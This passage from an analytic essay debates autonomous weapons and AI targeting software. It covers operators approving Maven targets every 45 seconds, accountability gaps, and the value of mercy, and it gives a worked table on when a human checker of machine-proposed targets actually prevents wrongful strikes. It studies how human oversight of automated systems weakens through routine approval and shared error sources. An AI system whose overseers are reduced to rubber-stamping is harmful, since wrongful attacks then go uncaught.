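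Schwarz and Renic think that real systems turn approval into routine. They cite a Bloomberg report that an operator using Maven could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, in a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept.'" This objection to Heller also supports him, because the operator is a human supervisor and his fourth step holds that such supervision is often worthless. The report is better evidence about armies, which seem to have used the time software saved them to attack more targets rather than to think longer about each one. An army that does this would probably hurry its certificates too.

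Bo goes further and argues that the choice between human and machine is a false one, since most armies intend to combine them. People label the data and build their assumptions into the software, for example that a man who keeps changing his telephone number is more likely to be a fighter. The software then influences what other people believe. She therefore wants to know how well humans and software perform together. Heller replies that some states, especially poorer ones, will use autonomous weapons in place of soldiers, citing Ukraine as an example. But he agrees that armies should study the combination, and says that only evidence can show whether the software's advice makes soldiers more or less accurate.

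Heller and Bo also disagree about blame. Heller argues that autonomous weapons would not create a new kind of unpunished killing, because a soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank commits no war crime either. Sometimes a machine might leave more people to hold responsible. If a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones, the officer who launched it may not have known of the fault, but the programmer may have. Bo sees no reason to accept the existing gap as inevitable. After a bad strike, the analyst can already blame the commander and the commander can blame the intelligence, and software gives them one more thing to blame. She notes that in aviation, automatic systems took over much of the flying while responsibility stayed with the pilot. An operator with 45 seconds for each target could well end up in the same position.

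### What compassion is worth

Critics often say that a soldier can take pity on someone and a machine cannot. Heller answers that the law does not depend on pity, since it protects civilians whatever a soldier feels and never obliges him to spare a lawful target. Compassion also cannot prevent honest mistakes, because a soldier who takes a civilian for a fighter does not know that there is a civilian to pity. Heller cites an estimate by Gregory McNeal that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. (CNA's figure for Afghanistan was lower.)

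This is his strongest point, though he slightly overstates it. Someone who hates the thought of killing a civilian may look again when something seems odd. The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes, before they were sure who was wearing them.

Heller says that when soldiers do know they are facing civilians, cruelty is much more common than mercy. He cites the Early Warning Project, which tracks mass killings and listed 20 places where armed forces or groups were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. But this measures only killings, and nobody counts the times soldiers held back. Mass killings are also usually organised, and the organisers would own the machines too. Heller answers that engineers could build in a ban on attacking civilians that no commander could override, and Ronald Arkin has proposed that changing such a rule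 should require two people with separate keys. That might stop a rogue officer, but not a government that wanted a massacre, because it would control both keys.

Heller's remaining claim is that mercy can do harm. During the Second World War, British soldiers at Anzio in Italy noticed a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had forgotten that they could see him. They talked it over and scared him away. Their sergeant told them that they should have killed him, because now he would tell his friends where the trenches were. Heller adds that the man may later have executed prisoners. He may also have harmed no one for the rest of the war. The story illustrates how mercy can do harm, but it does not show that mercy usually does more harm than good. In his rejoinder, Heller nevertheless maintains that sparing lawful targets is more likely to "dehumanize war than to humanize it".

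Schwarz and Renic worry less about single acts of mercy than about what happens when organisations turn killing into an anonymous, systematic process, and they say that history shows how dangerous this is. Heller objects that they never explain why machines with no concept of the value of life would lead to more violence. They do partly explain it, by arguing that people in such a process approve one killing after another without having to think about any of them. But this explanation also applies to bureaucracies staffed by humans.

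### A machine, a checker and 100 targets

Heller's rejoinder offers a simple rule: people should stay in the loop only if we cannot trust the weapon. The rule is incomplete, as an example with invented numbers shows. A machine proposes 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and a person reviews each one and can reject it.

| Checker | Wrong targets he catches | Right targets he rejects | Wrongful attacks | Right targets attacked | Wrongful share of all attacks |
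|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Rested | 80% | 10% | 2 | 81 | 2% |
| Frightened and quick to approve | 30% | 10% | 7 | 81 | 8% |
| Exhausted and muddled | 40% | 30% | 6 | 63 | 9% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 5 | 45 | 10% |

The machine is right about 90 of the 100 targets. The exhausted man is right about only 67, because he approves 63 of the right ones and rejects four of the wrong ones. But those four rejections prevent four wrongful attacks, so someone can be a safeguard even when he is impaired and less accurate than the machine.

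The checker who guesses prevents five wrong attacks, but only because he stops half of all attacks. One in ten of the attacks that go ahead is still wrong, and if his commanders ask the machine for more targets to replace the ones he stopped, the benefit disappears. A checker improves the choice of targets only if he rejects a larger share of the wrong targets than of the right ones.

So far the example assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. Now suppose that a rested expert consults the same outdated database that caused the machine's mistakes. He is also right about 90 targets in 100, but he makes the same ten mistakes as the machine, so he prevents no wrongful attacks. The exhausted man with a recent photograph is a better check because he can catch some of those mistakes.

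Real cases will often lie in between. If five of the ten wrong targets come from the shared database and the other five do not, the rested checker catches four and the exhausted one catches two. Resting the checker then saves two people or buildings from wrongful attack, compared with four before. An army that depends on a single source of information gains less from keeping its checkers rested.

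Checking also leads people to reject lawful targets. The exhausted man rejects 27 lawful targets, nearly seven for every wrongful attack he prevents, while the rested man rejects about one. If engineers improved the machine until only one proposal in 100 was wrong, the exhausted man would reject about 30 lawful targets to prevent 0.4 wrongful attacks, or 74 for each one. As the machine improves, Heller's rule eventually becomes sensible, and it does so sooner where a missed target can kill, like a missile approaching a ship, than where the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow.

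A machine can outperform a soldier and still do better with that soldier's help, so Heller's comparison of the two cannot settle whether to keep a human checker. That depends on how the human and machine perform together, which Bo wants armies to study.

### Error rates from the field

Several published figures from real weapons and units bear on this, but most address a narrower question than Heller's. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Typically, though, a pilot picks the target and the software steers the drone to it after jamming has cut the radio link. The figure therefore measures how often drones reach their targets, not whether the pilots chose the right people.

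Bloomberg's February 2024 report on Maven contains a direct comparison of the kind that Bo misses. People in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow. AI has improved so much since then that these numbers are no guide to what the software can do now. The test also covered only tanks, and the human analysts were presumably not under fire. Still, an army that can run this test on tanks could run it on farmers with sickles, after keeping some of the analysts awake for two nights.

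The closest thing to an error rate for choosing people as targets is the figure Israeli officers gave for Lavender, up to one in ten. Even if that figure is right, it applies to names on a list rather than deaths, and there is no comparable figure for intelligence officers who picked names by hand.

The cases from 2026 do not give an error rate. Calculating one from the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia would require knowing how many attacks such weapons made and how many people they detected but did not attack. Counting the school in Minab as the only mistake among some 13,500 American strikes in Iran would give a very low error rate, but it would be meaningless because nobody outside the military can tell how many of the records for the other strikes were wrong.

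### The freedom not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue that there would be a strong reason to keep a person in the final decision even if data eventually showed that machines outperform soldiers. The two Israeli law professors take no side on whether machines do outperform soldiers, but they accept for the sake of argument that machines may be more precise.

Shany and Shereshevsky start from the fact that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, so a soldier may always decline. They recall George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War, in which an enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along it half dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers no longer looked to him like a Fascist. Shany and Shereshevsky value the possibility that a soldier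 will hold back, even on a whim, and the hope this gives the person he is aiming at. Their argument does not depend on compassion, so Heller's list of crueller emotions does not refute it.

They picture an autonomous weapon as one that attacks every lawful target it finds. They think this injures the dignity of everyone involved, because it fixes the outcome in advance. They also expect it to make war more destructive, since armies would always use all the force the law allows. They find some support for human control in the principles behind the law of war and more in human rights law, but they doubt that states will accept this argument.

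They concede that a dramatic reduction in harm from using machines might outweigh their argument. They also concede that engineers might build weapons that sometimes refrain from lawful attacks, but they see few signs that any state plans to build them.

The fear of unlimited force seems overstated, because commanders would still decide how many weapons to launch, and where. Some of the soldier's discretion would pass to them. But a commander who launched a weapon an hour ago cannot see the man with the trousers, so the chance to hold back because of something nobody foresaw would be lost.

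Combat stress makes almost no difference to this argument. Shany and Shereshevsky require only the formal ability to refuse, however much pressure the person is under. An exhausted recruit has that ability, and so does an operator who accepts a new target every 45 seconds. For this reason they treat software that only recommends targets more leniently than autonomous weapons, though they leave open whether its recommendations are accurate enough. A checker who never catches a mistake could fully meet their condition. The freedom they defend mainly protects enemy soldiers. The man Orwell chose not to shoot was a lawful target, so sparing him was an act of mercy and did not prevent a wrongful killing.
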